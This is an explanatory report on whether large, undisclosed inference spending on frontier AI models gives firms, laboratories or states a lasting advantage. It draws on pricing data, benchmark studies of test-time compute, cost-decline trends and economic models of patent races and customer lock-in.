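# Private advantage from undisclosed high-budget inference on frontier models

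## What a large inference budget is and when its use is hidden

Inference means running a trained AI model to get answers or work from it. Everyone who rents a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is paying for inference, and most pay a few dollars at a time. Some users spend thousands of times more on a single problem, because the same model often does better when it works longer or tries more times. Few of them disclose what they spent or what they found. This spending may give a firm, a laboratory or a state a lasting advantage, or the advantage may fade as prices fall and rivals buy the same results for less. The spending may also be mostly a race in which each party pays to keep up with the others and the group as a whole loses.

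In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, compared training a model to sending someone through school and university, and inference to the time that person then spends on the job. An employee with ten minutes to write a report hands in a first draft, but with a thousand minutes they can criticize the draft and rewrite it. The developer pays for training once, while the user pays for the extra inference on every task. Ord estimated that using inference to get the improvement that ten times more training would have brought makes each use about ten times as expensive. He concluded that the period in which rich and poor users had the same AI was over.

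### Tokens, prices and agents

Providers charge by the token, a small unit of text. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, a token can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The bill is the number of tokens times the price per token. OpenAI explains that there are separate rates for input (what the model reads), cached input (text the provider has kept ready from an earlier request) and output (what the model writes). Output includes the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which Google Cloud bills at the same rate as the answer, so longer reasoning raises the bill.

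In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has the same figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and a quarter of them for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from a promotional $2 and $10 to $4 and $20 on December 1. At the cheap end, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, paid $0.30 and $1.20 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at peak hours. Output alone then costs:

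| Model | 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $20 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (peak) | $1.20 | $120 | $12,000 |

These are list prices, and a laboratory that runs its own model pays only for its chips, power and staff. A model with cheaper tokens can also cost more per answer. On 60 competition mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues paid an average of $0.175 per problem for single attempts by GLM-5, which got 65% right. Claude Opus 5.5, whose output tokens cost six times as much, got 95% right for an average of $0.103 per problem.

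Agents can use ten billion tokens, which nobody does by typing questions into a chat window. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, such as a command line, reads the result and goes on to the next step without waiting for a person. In early 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, described setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. Each agent claimed a task by writing a text file, did the work and merged it with the others' code, and then a script started a new session. Over two weeks the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000.

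The agents read about 14 times as much as they wrote, partly because each new session began with no memory of the project. The cost therefore depends heavily on caching. At Fable 5.2's prices, the same traffic would cost $21,600 without caching and about $6,000 if nearly all the input came from the cache at $0.20 per million tokens.

### Two firms with the same question

Suppose two firms rent Claude Fable 5.2 to answer the same question, such as how to make a lighter turbine blade or what a listed company will earn next quarter. One firm has an inference budget of $10,000 and the other has $10 million. An inference budget is what a user spends on running a model, in tokens or money, for one task or over a period. If we ignore the cost of input, the first firm gets 250 million tokens of output and the second gets 250 billion.

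The second firm's private advantage is what it gains over the first by spending more. It may gain nothing, if $10,000 was enough to find the answer or if no amount of money would have been. The advantage is durable if it lasts after the first firm can buy the same result at an ordinary price. The cost of the $10 million result has to fall a thousandfold, or halve about ten times, before a $10,000 budget can cover it. Lower token prices reduce that cost (Anthropic cut its rates by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2), and so do better models that need fewer tokens. But by then the second firm may have taken out a patent or won over the customers, and those advantages do not shrink at the same rate as the cost of inference.

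### One long attempt or many

A user can spend the money on one long attempt, in which each step builds on the ones before, or on many separate attempts whose results the user then combines or chooses between. This report calls the first serial spending and the second parallel spending. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes roughly the same distinction.

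Serial inference is simple to organize because all the computation goes to a single candidate. But Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a model that starts from a misconception has to correct itself along the same path, with no other attempt to fall back on. Revision can also spoil a good answer. Yang and colleagues calculate that revision changes accuracy by (1 − p)r − pd, where p is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d is the share of right answers that it ruins. Accuracy therefore improves only when p is below r/(r + d). If revision repairs 20% of the wrong answers and ruins 5% of the right ones, it helps a model that starts below 80% accuracy and harms one that starts above.

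If a firm runs N independent attempts in parallel, each with probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and the two firms can afford a thousand attempts and a million. On a question where one attempt in a hundred succeeds, both firms are practically certain to get a right answer, so the extra $9,990,000 buys almost nothing. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the smaller budget gives a 0.1% chance and the larger a 63% chance. At one in a billion, even the larger budget gives only a 0.1% chance.

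Parallel spending therefore gives a firm an advantage only on problems within a certain range of difficulty, and extending that range to harder problems takes much more computation. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, each additional one often takes exponentially more.

All this assumes that the firm can recognize the right answer among a million candidates. The chance of ending up with a right answer is the chance that the pool contains one times the chance of then picking it, and the latter can be low. Yang and colleagues had each of five cheap models write three programs for each of 100 programming tasks, then compared two ways of choosing from the same pools. Having the model judge its own candidates produced 376 correct submissions out of 500, while running the programs on the example cases that came with each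 task produced 453. Judging did worse than a single attempt, though mainly because the judge sometimes returned no usable choice. Hariri and colleagues add that an imperfect check lets through more false answers as the number of candidates grows. A large parallel budget should therefore help most on questions like the turbine blade, where a simulation or a test rig can rule out failures, and less on next quarter's earnings, which nobody can check until the company reports them.

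Teams of agents combine the two methods and also divide the labour. Dividing the labour works only if the task can be split into separate parts. Carlini's 16 agents made good progress while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, but when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Fifteen of the sixteen were in effect a waste of money until Carlini split the job by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part.

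Spending more can also get results sooner. A thousand attempts run in parallel need not take longer than one, and providers charge more for faster service. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster. OpenAI's "Ultrafast" service for GPT-6.2 costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027, while a customer who can wait eight hours for an answer may get 40% off.

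### A larger budget or a better model

Spending more on a model that others can rent is different from having a model that they cannot, but discussions of AI advantage often conflate the two. A 2026 result in mathematics is closer to the first case. Anthropic produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with an internal model that the company describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which outside customers can rent. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days and wrote about six billion output tokens. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, this would have cost an outside customer about $300,000. A firm with $10 million to spend could buy that much output more than thirty times over, while a firm with $10,000 could buy about a thirtieth of it.

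In the other, described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased model improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of certain points lie where the hypothesis predicts, and the model raised that to 67.2%. It used 31 million output tokens, which would cost between $1,200 and $1,600 at list prices for Anthropic's top models. Almost anyone could have paid that, but outsiders did not have access to the model.

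The first case also depended on more than budget. The early attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project, and the work succeeded only after Anthropic moved it to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which. Skill in organizing agents is a third factor that a rival cannot simply buy.

Two customers who pay the same price may not get the same model. Anthropic automatically sends many Fable 5.2 queries on biology and cybersecurity to weaker models, and lifts some of these limits for verified teams. Any advantage a team gains from this permission is an advantage in access, however much the team then spends.

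The distinction between a larger inference budget and a better model is less clear inside a laboratory. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* separates inference that improves a model's performance for outside users from inference that forms part of training. In the second case, a developer can run a model at great length, train the next model to reach the same quality immediately, and repeat. This turns a larger budget into a better model, which a firm renting by the token normally cannot do.

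### What a heavy spender can hide

Use of a large inference budget is undisclosed when the spender keeps at least one of three things from rivals and authorities: how much it spent, what it was trying to do, or what it found. This is not in itself unusual or illegal, since companies rarely publish their research plans.

The amount of inference matters to rivals, who have to decide whether to match it, and to governments. Some rules use training compute to identify powerful AI, and GovAI warns that rapid growth in inference could undermine them, because the same model may be harmless on one budget and much less so on another. The purpose matters more to the people it affects, such as the owner of software that someone is searching for flaws, or a company that someone is preparing to buy. The result matters most to people who trade with its holder without knowing what the holder knows, and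 to researchers who may be about to spend the same money on finding the same thing.

A firm can disclose some facts about its inference use and conceal others. For example, it could tell investors how much it spends on AI without disclosing its trades. Anthropic published its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem along with the method and token count, but not the cost in dollars.

A firm can hide how much inference it buys from rivals but not from the provider, which needs the amount for billing. The provider may also know the purpose. Anthropic by default keeps Fable prompts and responses for 30 days for safety monitoring, although eligible customers can use the model with no retention. If a firm runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, no provider sees its use.

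### New wealth and rent

If the $10 million firm designs a lighter turbine blade, airlines burn less fuel and the world is richer. The firm may still collect rent, meaning income above the minimum it would have accepted to do the work. If it earns $100 million and would have done the work for $15 million, the rent is $85 million, but nobody is worse off than before the blade existed.

Suppose a firm spends $10 million on inference to forecast a company's earnings and works out, a day before the announcement, that shares selling at $100 are worth $101. It buys 20 million shares and gains $20 million, which the sellers would have made if they had kept them. After paying for inference, the firm has a $10 million profit, which is rent because it comes at the sellers' expense. The $10 million spent on inference is a net loss to society unless other people benefit from having an accurate price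 a day sooner.

Economists have closely studied one race of this second kind, high-frequency trading, in which firms use automated trading to react within millionths of a second. When a price moves on one exchange, the first firm to reach another exchange can still trade there at the old price, so firms have paid for faster cables, radio links and computers next door to the exchange. As with inference, firms spend privately on a technical edge over rivals who see the same public information, and outsiders can hardly tell who spends what. But exchanges put a time stamp on every order, and some of their records include the orders that arrived too late, so researchers have been able to work out who wins these races and what they cost other investors. The nearest equivalent for inference is the providers' billing data, which is private. The comparison is also imperfect because a firm that spends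 $10 million on inference may find something that nobody else was about to find, while a fast trader gets to something only a moment before a rival would have.

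## The case that large budgets buy a lasting advantage

The argument that heavy spending on inference gives a lasting advantage has four premises:

1. More inference gives better results.
2. The best results cost more every year, so fewer users can pay for them.
3. Many rewards go to whoever is ahead, so even a small lead can be worth a lot.
4. The leader can turn early gains into capital, patents, data or customers that outlast the lead.

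If only the first two premises hold, heavy spenders get better results for a while. The third explains why they would pay so much for a small improvement, and the fourth would make the advantage last. The evidence is strongest for the first premise and weakest for the fourth.

### The end of equal access

Toby Ord made the first part of this argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025, and again that October in his report for GovAI. He started from Andy Warhol's remark that rich and poor Americans drink the same Coca-Cola, and that no amount of money can buy a better one. For a time AI was like this. Ord told 80,000 Hours that anyone could get the best system in the world for $20 a month, less than the price of a can of Coke a day. But providers have to pay for extra inference with every answer, and OpenAI soon introduced a subscription at ten times the price for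 the version that used the most inference.

Users can also concentrate extra inference on the tasks where it helps, whereas a larger model costs more to run on every task. Ord's report for GovAI gives the example of spending 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simpler one. Extra inference helps most on tasks with objectively checkable answers and on tasks that take people a long time. A firm willing to spend a lot on the few questions that matter most to it can therefore benefit even if it can't afford to use expensive AI all day.

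In the interview, Ord forecast unequal access only for the next couple of years, and he was unsure whether expensive tiers would make money. If a provider charges ten times as much and fewer than a tenth of its customers upgrade, it earns less from the new tier than from the one below. If a fifth of them upgrade, it earns more and has a reason to add an even more expensive tier.

### How much more inference improves results

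The most careful test of the first premise comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Testers usually give a model a modest number of tokens and one chance to answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the token limit to between ten and a thousand times the usual default and let the models keep trying. They tested 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

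The main experiment covered five of the benchmarks and six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted each task in ten separate runs. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended if a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. In five of the ten runs, the system told the model only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it told the model whether the answer was right (or, on the medical benchmark, gave it a partial score), and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer.

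For the two cybersecurity benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues reused data from the institute's earlier tests, in which the models also learned whether they had succeeded. Ten models attempted capture-the-flag tasks, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain over the usual budget (points) | Models still improving at the cap |
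|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 problems in advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Some |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 software tasks on a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering tasks | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
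| HealthBench (Hard) | 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Capture-the-flag | 71 hacking tasks | – | 50 million | – | All 10 |
| The Last Ones | 1 attack in 32 steps | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

A model counts as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the cap. On The Last Ones, only the oldest and newest models had stopped improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the attack.

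The gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by very different factors. On Terminal-Bench the cap was only 37% above the top of the usual range. If the score kept rising at the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, which is close to the 12 on FrontierMath and more than the 6 on Humanity's Last Exam. The same calculation gives about 1 point for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. The evidence for a low return is therefore much stronger in medicine than on command-line tasks.

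The gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread was almost as large as the average gain, and 12 problems is a small sample. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model could not tell which. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. However, they used one simple set-up throughout and regard their results as a lower bound on what inference can do.

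The budgets were small for a heavy spender. Even if all 100 million tokens in the largest runs had been output tokens, they would cost $4,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's current price. The study therefore shows that going from a few dollars to a few thousand can make a large difference on some tasks. It did not compare budgets of $10,000 and $10 million. The nearest evidence on larger budgets is Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which used six billion output tokens, 60 times the study's largest cap.

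### Newer models and long attempts

The advantage of a large budget might shrink by itself if each new model needed less inference to do the same work. McFadyen and colleagues found only partial support for this. Newer models solved tasks with fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis. On all six, they could solve a larger share of tasks, counting a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least two separate runs. On most of the benchmarks, these gains were larger on harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably, except in medicine.

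On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early as budgets grew, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A user with a large budget can therefore get more out of a new model than an old one. But newer models also begin to succeed at lower budgets, so users with small budgets gain from each release, and the study does not show whose gain is larger.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the chance rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Splitting began to help at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath.

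On hard problems, making more attempts is worthwhile only once each attempt is long enough. This favours heavy spenders because each useful attempt costs more, so a small firm cannot rely on getting lucky with a few cheap ones.

### Why it helps to know whether an answer is right

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more than one answer raised its success rate by 25 points when it learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. On the other three benchmarks in the main experiment, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

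One reason is that models without feedback tend to settle on an answer and stop searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and only 2% because it had used up its tokens. Telling a model that its answer is wrong can prompt it to try another. The runs that succeeded with feedback took slightly more submissions on average than those that succeeded without it, so feedback helped more by keeping the search going than by speeding it up. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so a model could not succeed by trying each option in turn.

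Feedback also saves money on tasks where it does not change the final result much. On Terminal-Bench, models that were told whether they were right needed 5 answers to get 90% of the benefit of resubmitting, while models without feedback needed 14.

A firm can get feedback on a model's outputs from a test suite, a proof checker or a laboratory experiment. If it has a good private test, such as an accurate simulator for turbine blades, it can get results that a rival with the same model and budget cannot match. Some of the apparent advantage from inference may therefore come from owning the test.

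### The rising cost of the best results

The main evidence for the second premise comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of the website Artificial Analysis, always using the cheapest provider. The research group Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock mathematics competition and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). Gundlach and colleagues multiplied price by token count to get the cost of running each model on each test, then tracked the cost of whichever model held the record at the time.

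The price of a token mostly fell over the same period, but the cost of setting a record can still rise if each improvement needs enough extra tokens to outweigh the price cut. In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a 1% improvement takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from higher spending by comparing how fast scores rose overall with how fast they rose among models adjusted to the same cost. On the science questions, progress at a fixed cost was only about half as fast. Cost mattered much less on the other two tests, where record scores improved 12% and 14% faster than cost-adjusted scores. The researchers suggest that better training contributed more to progress on those tests. The extent to which progress depended on higher spending therefore varied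 even among these three benchmarks.

The estimate rests on only five to seven record-setting models per test. The most expensive runs through all of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars, which most firms could pay. The price of a $1,000 run would take more than eight years to reach $10 million if it tripled every year, and about three years if it rose 18-fold every year. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best performance may become concentrated among users with large budgets, but on their figures this could happen soon or not for a long time.

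In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord looked for the same trend in agents that write software. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Ord used a METR chart of performance against cost to work out what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest point, but $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, which were about an hour and a half. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Ord compared peak performance to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical. He cautioned that the prices for the OpenAI models were estimates and might be several times too high.

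Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a longer task naturally uses more compute, just as it takes a person more hours. On this view, the cost should be measured as a share of what a human would charge. If an agent does a month of work for 5% of a month's wages, the bill may be large, but any firm that could have hired the person can afford the agent. This limits the second premise, because rising bills exclude smaller rivals when the price of the best results rises faster than the value of the work, as it did for o3 at the end of its range, but not when agents are taking on larger jobs that those firms already pay for.

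### Diminishing returns

An obvious objection to the argument is that extra inference has diminishing returns. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) examines data in which scores rose by roughly equal amounts each time the number of tokens was multiplied by the same factor. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, with the earlier model that he assumed it was built on. The score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by 34 percentage points, of which he attributed 6 to better training and 28 to reasoning that was up to 30 times as long. Across three benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain. This supports the first premise, but it also means the next 28 points, if they were available at all, would require another thirtyfold increase in reasoning length.

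In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that models' scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens. The study grouped models by half-year of release and by the number of tokens they used, then averaged the top ten scores in each group. Scores levelled off in every period, and the models that used the most tokens usually did not score highest. Ruiloba Portilla did the study for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international limit on the computation used to train AI. Heavy inference might undermine such a limit.

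The level at which this happens has generally risen over time, and it depends on the model and the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released together, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On an easier benchmark, the smaller model gained more. Inference and training therefore work best together, and a heavy spender with a weak model will waste much of its money.

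Ruiloba Portilla also estimated that matching a model trained with ten times more computation took about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), though the token counts given for the main example, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14. Ord's rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* is nearly the same. It gives a tenfold increase in inference a weight of 0.7 relative to a tenfold increase in training.

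A user who spends 25 times as much can get today roughly what others will later get at the normal price from a model trained with ten times the computation. Training computation grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Epoch AI figures that GovAI cites. At that rate the lead would last about 17 months, or less if training methods also improved. It would last longer if that growth has slowed, as Ord believes it has.

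The plateaus may be less firm than they look. Ruiloba Portilla mostly compared different models at the settings people happened to test, whereas the AI Security Institute gave the same models more and more tokens and found that they were still improving on several tasks. Scores also have to level off as they approach 100%, even if more computation could still help on harder problems. And GovAI points out that laboratories have been raising the limit on how much computation a model can use, with OpenAI's o3 able to use 10,000 times more than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

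An average score also doesn't show whether a model can solve the particular problem a user cares about. For a firm that needs one problem solved, a rise in a benchmark score from 60% to 61% matters little unless its problem is in the additional 1%. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that returns are logarithmic and that this probably limits widespread use. But it suggests that logarithmic returns may not matter much if there are thresholds, such that a $100,000 query solves an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. The post leaves open whether such thresholds are common.

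### When only first place pays

A small improvement can be worth millions if only the winner is rewarded, even when the technology itself has no threshold. Suppose two firms are racing to patent the same turbine blade, which is worth $100 million to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each spends $100,000 on inference and has a 50% chance of winning. One of them then raises its budget to $1 million. Returns diminish so sharply that, with ten times the money, its chance of finding the design in any given month (if nobody has found it yet) is only a fifth higher than before.

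In the simplest models of patent races, a firm's chance of winning is its own speed divided by the combined speed of all the firms. Here that is 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%. The extra $900,000 raises the firm's expected winnings by $4.5 million.

Another tenfold increase, to $10 million, would raise the firm's chance of winning the patent to 59%. That adds $4.5 million in expected winnings but costs another $9 million, so the firm should stop earlier. If the patent were worth $1 billion, the same increase would add $45 million, well above its cost. Diminishing returns therefore limit how much a firm should spend, but the limit rises with the prize. The calculation assumes that the rival does not respond. If both firms spend $1 million, each again has a 50% chance and has $900,000 less, although the blade arrives somewhat sooner.

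Economists have studied races of this kind since the late 1970s. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on that work, including models by Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), to analyse competition between AI laboratories.

Patents are an extreme case because the law gives the whole right to one party. In many other races, the loser still gets much of the reward. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured this in structural biology, using a public archive called the Protein Data Bank to identify teams racing to publish the same discovery. The losing teams received 21% fewer citations. According to a summary by Kellogg Insight (2025), the sample contained more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017, and second-place papers were almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. In a 2020 draft, Hill and Stein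 concluded that the contests were "not winner-take-all".

The difference greatly affects how much a firm should spend. If the loser in the turbine race got 79% as much as the winner, first place would be worth only $21 million more than second. The extra $900,000 would then raise expected winnings by about $950,000 and barely pay for itself. Large inference budgets are therefore most attractive where the loser gets almost nothing, as with a patent, an exclusive contract or a trade that only one party can make. By contrast, a firm that uses AI to run its own warehouses better keeps most of the benefit even if a competitor did the same thing a month earlier.

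### Turning a lead into something that lasts

A patent is also the clearest example of an asset that outlasts the lead, since it usually runs for 20 years from the filing date. If the cost of a given result falls by a factor of five to ten each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, then after three to four and a half years a firm can get for $10,000 what cost its rival $10 million. By then the firm can find the same blade, but the patent bars it from selling it. The patent requires the owner to publish the invention, so rivals can learn from it and design around it, though they may not learn how much inference the owner used.

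A state might gain a lasting advantage by stealing information. The simulated attack in The Last Ones aims to steal sensitive data from a protected database. A government that did this to a rival would still have the data after the rival had bought enough inference to find and fix the weaknesses that the attack exploited.

Capital is a less certain route. A firm that makes a profit can spend it on more inference and try again. The GovAI report describes a strong form of this, in which a laboratory runs AI workers that cost much less than people and uses the profits to buy computing power for more of them. But Ord notes there that if the best performance depends on heavy inference, these workers can cost far more to run, which leaves less profit to reinvest. The second premise of the argument thus works against part of the fourth.

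Customers may stay with whoever served them first. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and grouped users by the month they started. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active after five months, a much larger share than in later groups. The study attributes this to users building their systems around the first model that solved their problem. It calls this "First-to-Solve as Durable Advantage" and adds that a model has only a short time to win such users before others catch up.

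*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) has figures that also support this case. Only 35.8% of the applications in its OpenRouter data used two or more models in the latest month, and the typical application sent all its tokens to one model.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Even in the most loyal groups, about 60% of users had left after five months. Early users may also be more committed than later ones for reasons unrelated to lock-in, and an application may use one model because it works. Above all, these are customers of companies that sell models, while this report is about companies that use them heavily. A firm that spends $10 million on inference to build a better accounting program might keep its customers in the same way, but that would depend on how hard it is to switch accounting programs.

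The last route is to use inference to produce training data for a better model. The best-documented case is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which GovAI describes in detail. DeepMind had a model play 25,000 games against itself, searching thousands of possible continuations to choose better moves than the model could pick unaided. It then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved model. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none.

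Part of the gain from DeepMind's search therefore stayed in the model. On the Elo scale of playing strength, the final program rated 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. With search switched off, it still rated 3,055, which is professional level. The model had started from random play, so all of that strength came from training. But the large gap between the two ratings shows that much of the program's strength still depended on running search at every move.

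In October 2025, Ord was uncertain whether the method would work as well for language models as it had for Go, which has clear rules and a definite winner. It might stall quickly, or work only in fields like mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answers. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for it are in place, since models have been getting smaller relative to their training and the cost of running them has been falling fast. However, Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether laboratories are using the method.

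If large budgets do buy a lasting advantage, the laboratories benefit most, which fits the concern Ord put first in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He was less worried about rich customers on the open market than about a company, or its home government, using a million times the normal inference on something important to itself.

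## The case that the advantage fades

If a heavy spender's inference budget is k times its rival's, and the price of a given result falls by a factor of r each year, the rival can afford the same result after ln k / ln r years. When prices fall tenfold a year, a budget a thousand times larger gives a lead of three years. Each additional year of lead requires a budget ten times larger, so a long lead quickly becomes too expensive for anyone. Rivals may catch up sooner if they can copy the result instead of paying to find it again.

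### How fast the price of a result falls

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) makes this argument in reply to Toby Ord. Ord had argued that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which users then have to pay for. Epoch AI accepts much of this but objects that Ord's cost figures cover only models that were the best available when they came out, so they don't show how cheap the same ability becomes later.

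The main example is FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting did as well with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but over eight months that is a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general rate of decline at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

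The matching estimate by Gundlach and colleagues in *The Price of Progress* has wide margins of error:

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Years until the price falls a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.1 (2.8 to 7.7) |
| Mock mathematics competition | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 2.8 (2.1 to 4.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 4.5 (2.0 to never) |

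The estimate for software, where firms already use agents most heavily, is based on only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall in prices.

The price of reaching the highest scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take two years for the highest scores and thirteen for the lowest. This supports the case that leads fade, because a heavy spender's lead is in the highest scores. In mathematics, models costing ten cents to run through the test took about three months to match the earlier scores of models costing a dollar. But on the science questions, the best score available below a fixed cost had almost stopped rising by late 2025, so those who spend little do not catch up on every test.

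Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the decline. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take 17 years. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. They based this estimate on models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps the price of running them close to cost. Developers have learned to train small models to imitate the output of large ones (distillation) and to make models reason more briefly.

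These methods may have limits. Epoch AI suspects that below a certain size a model cannot be a good general agent, however its developer trains it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do unusually well on benchmarks, so the price of using a model for real work may be falling more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

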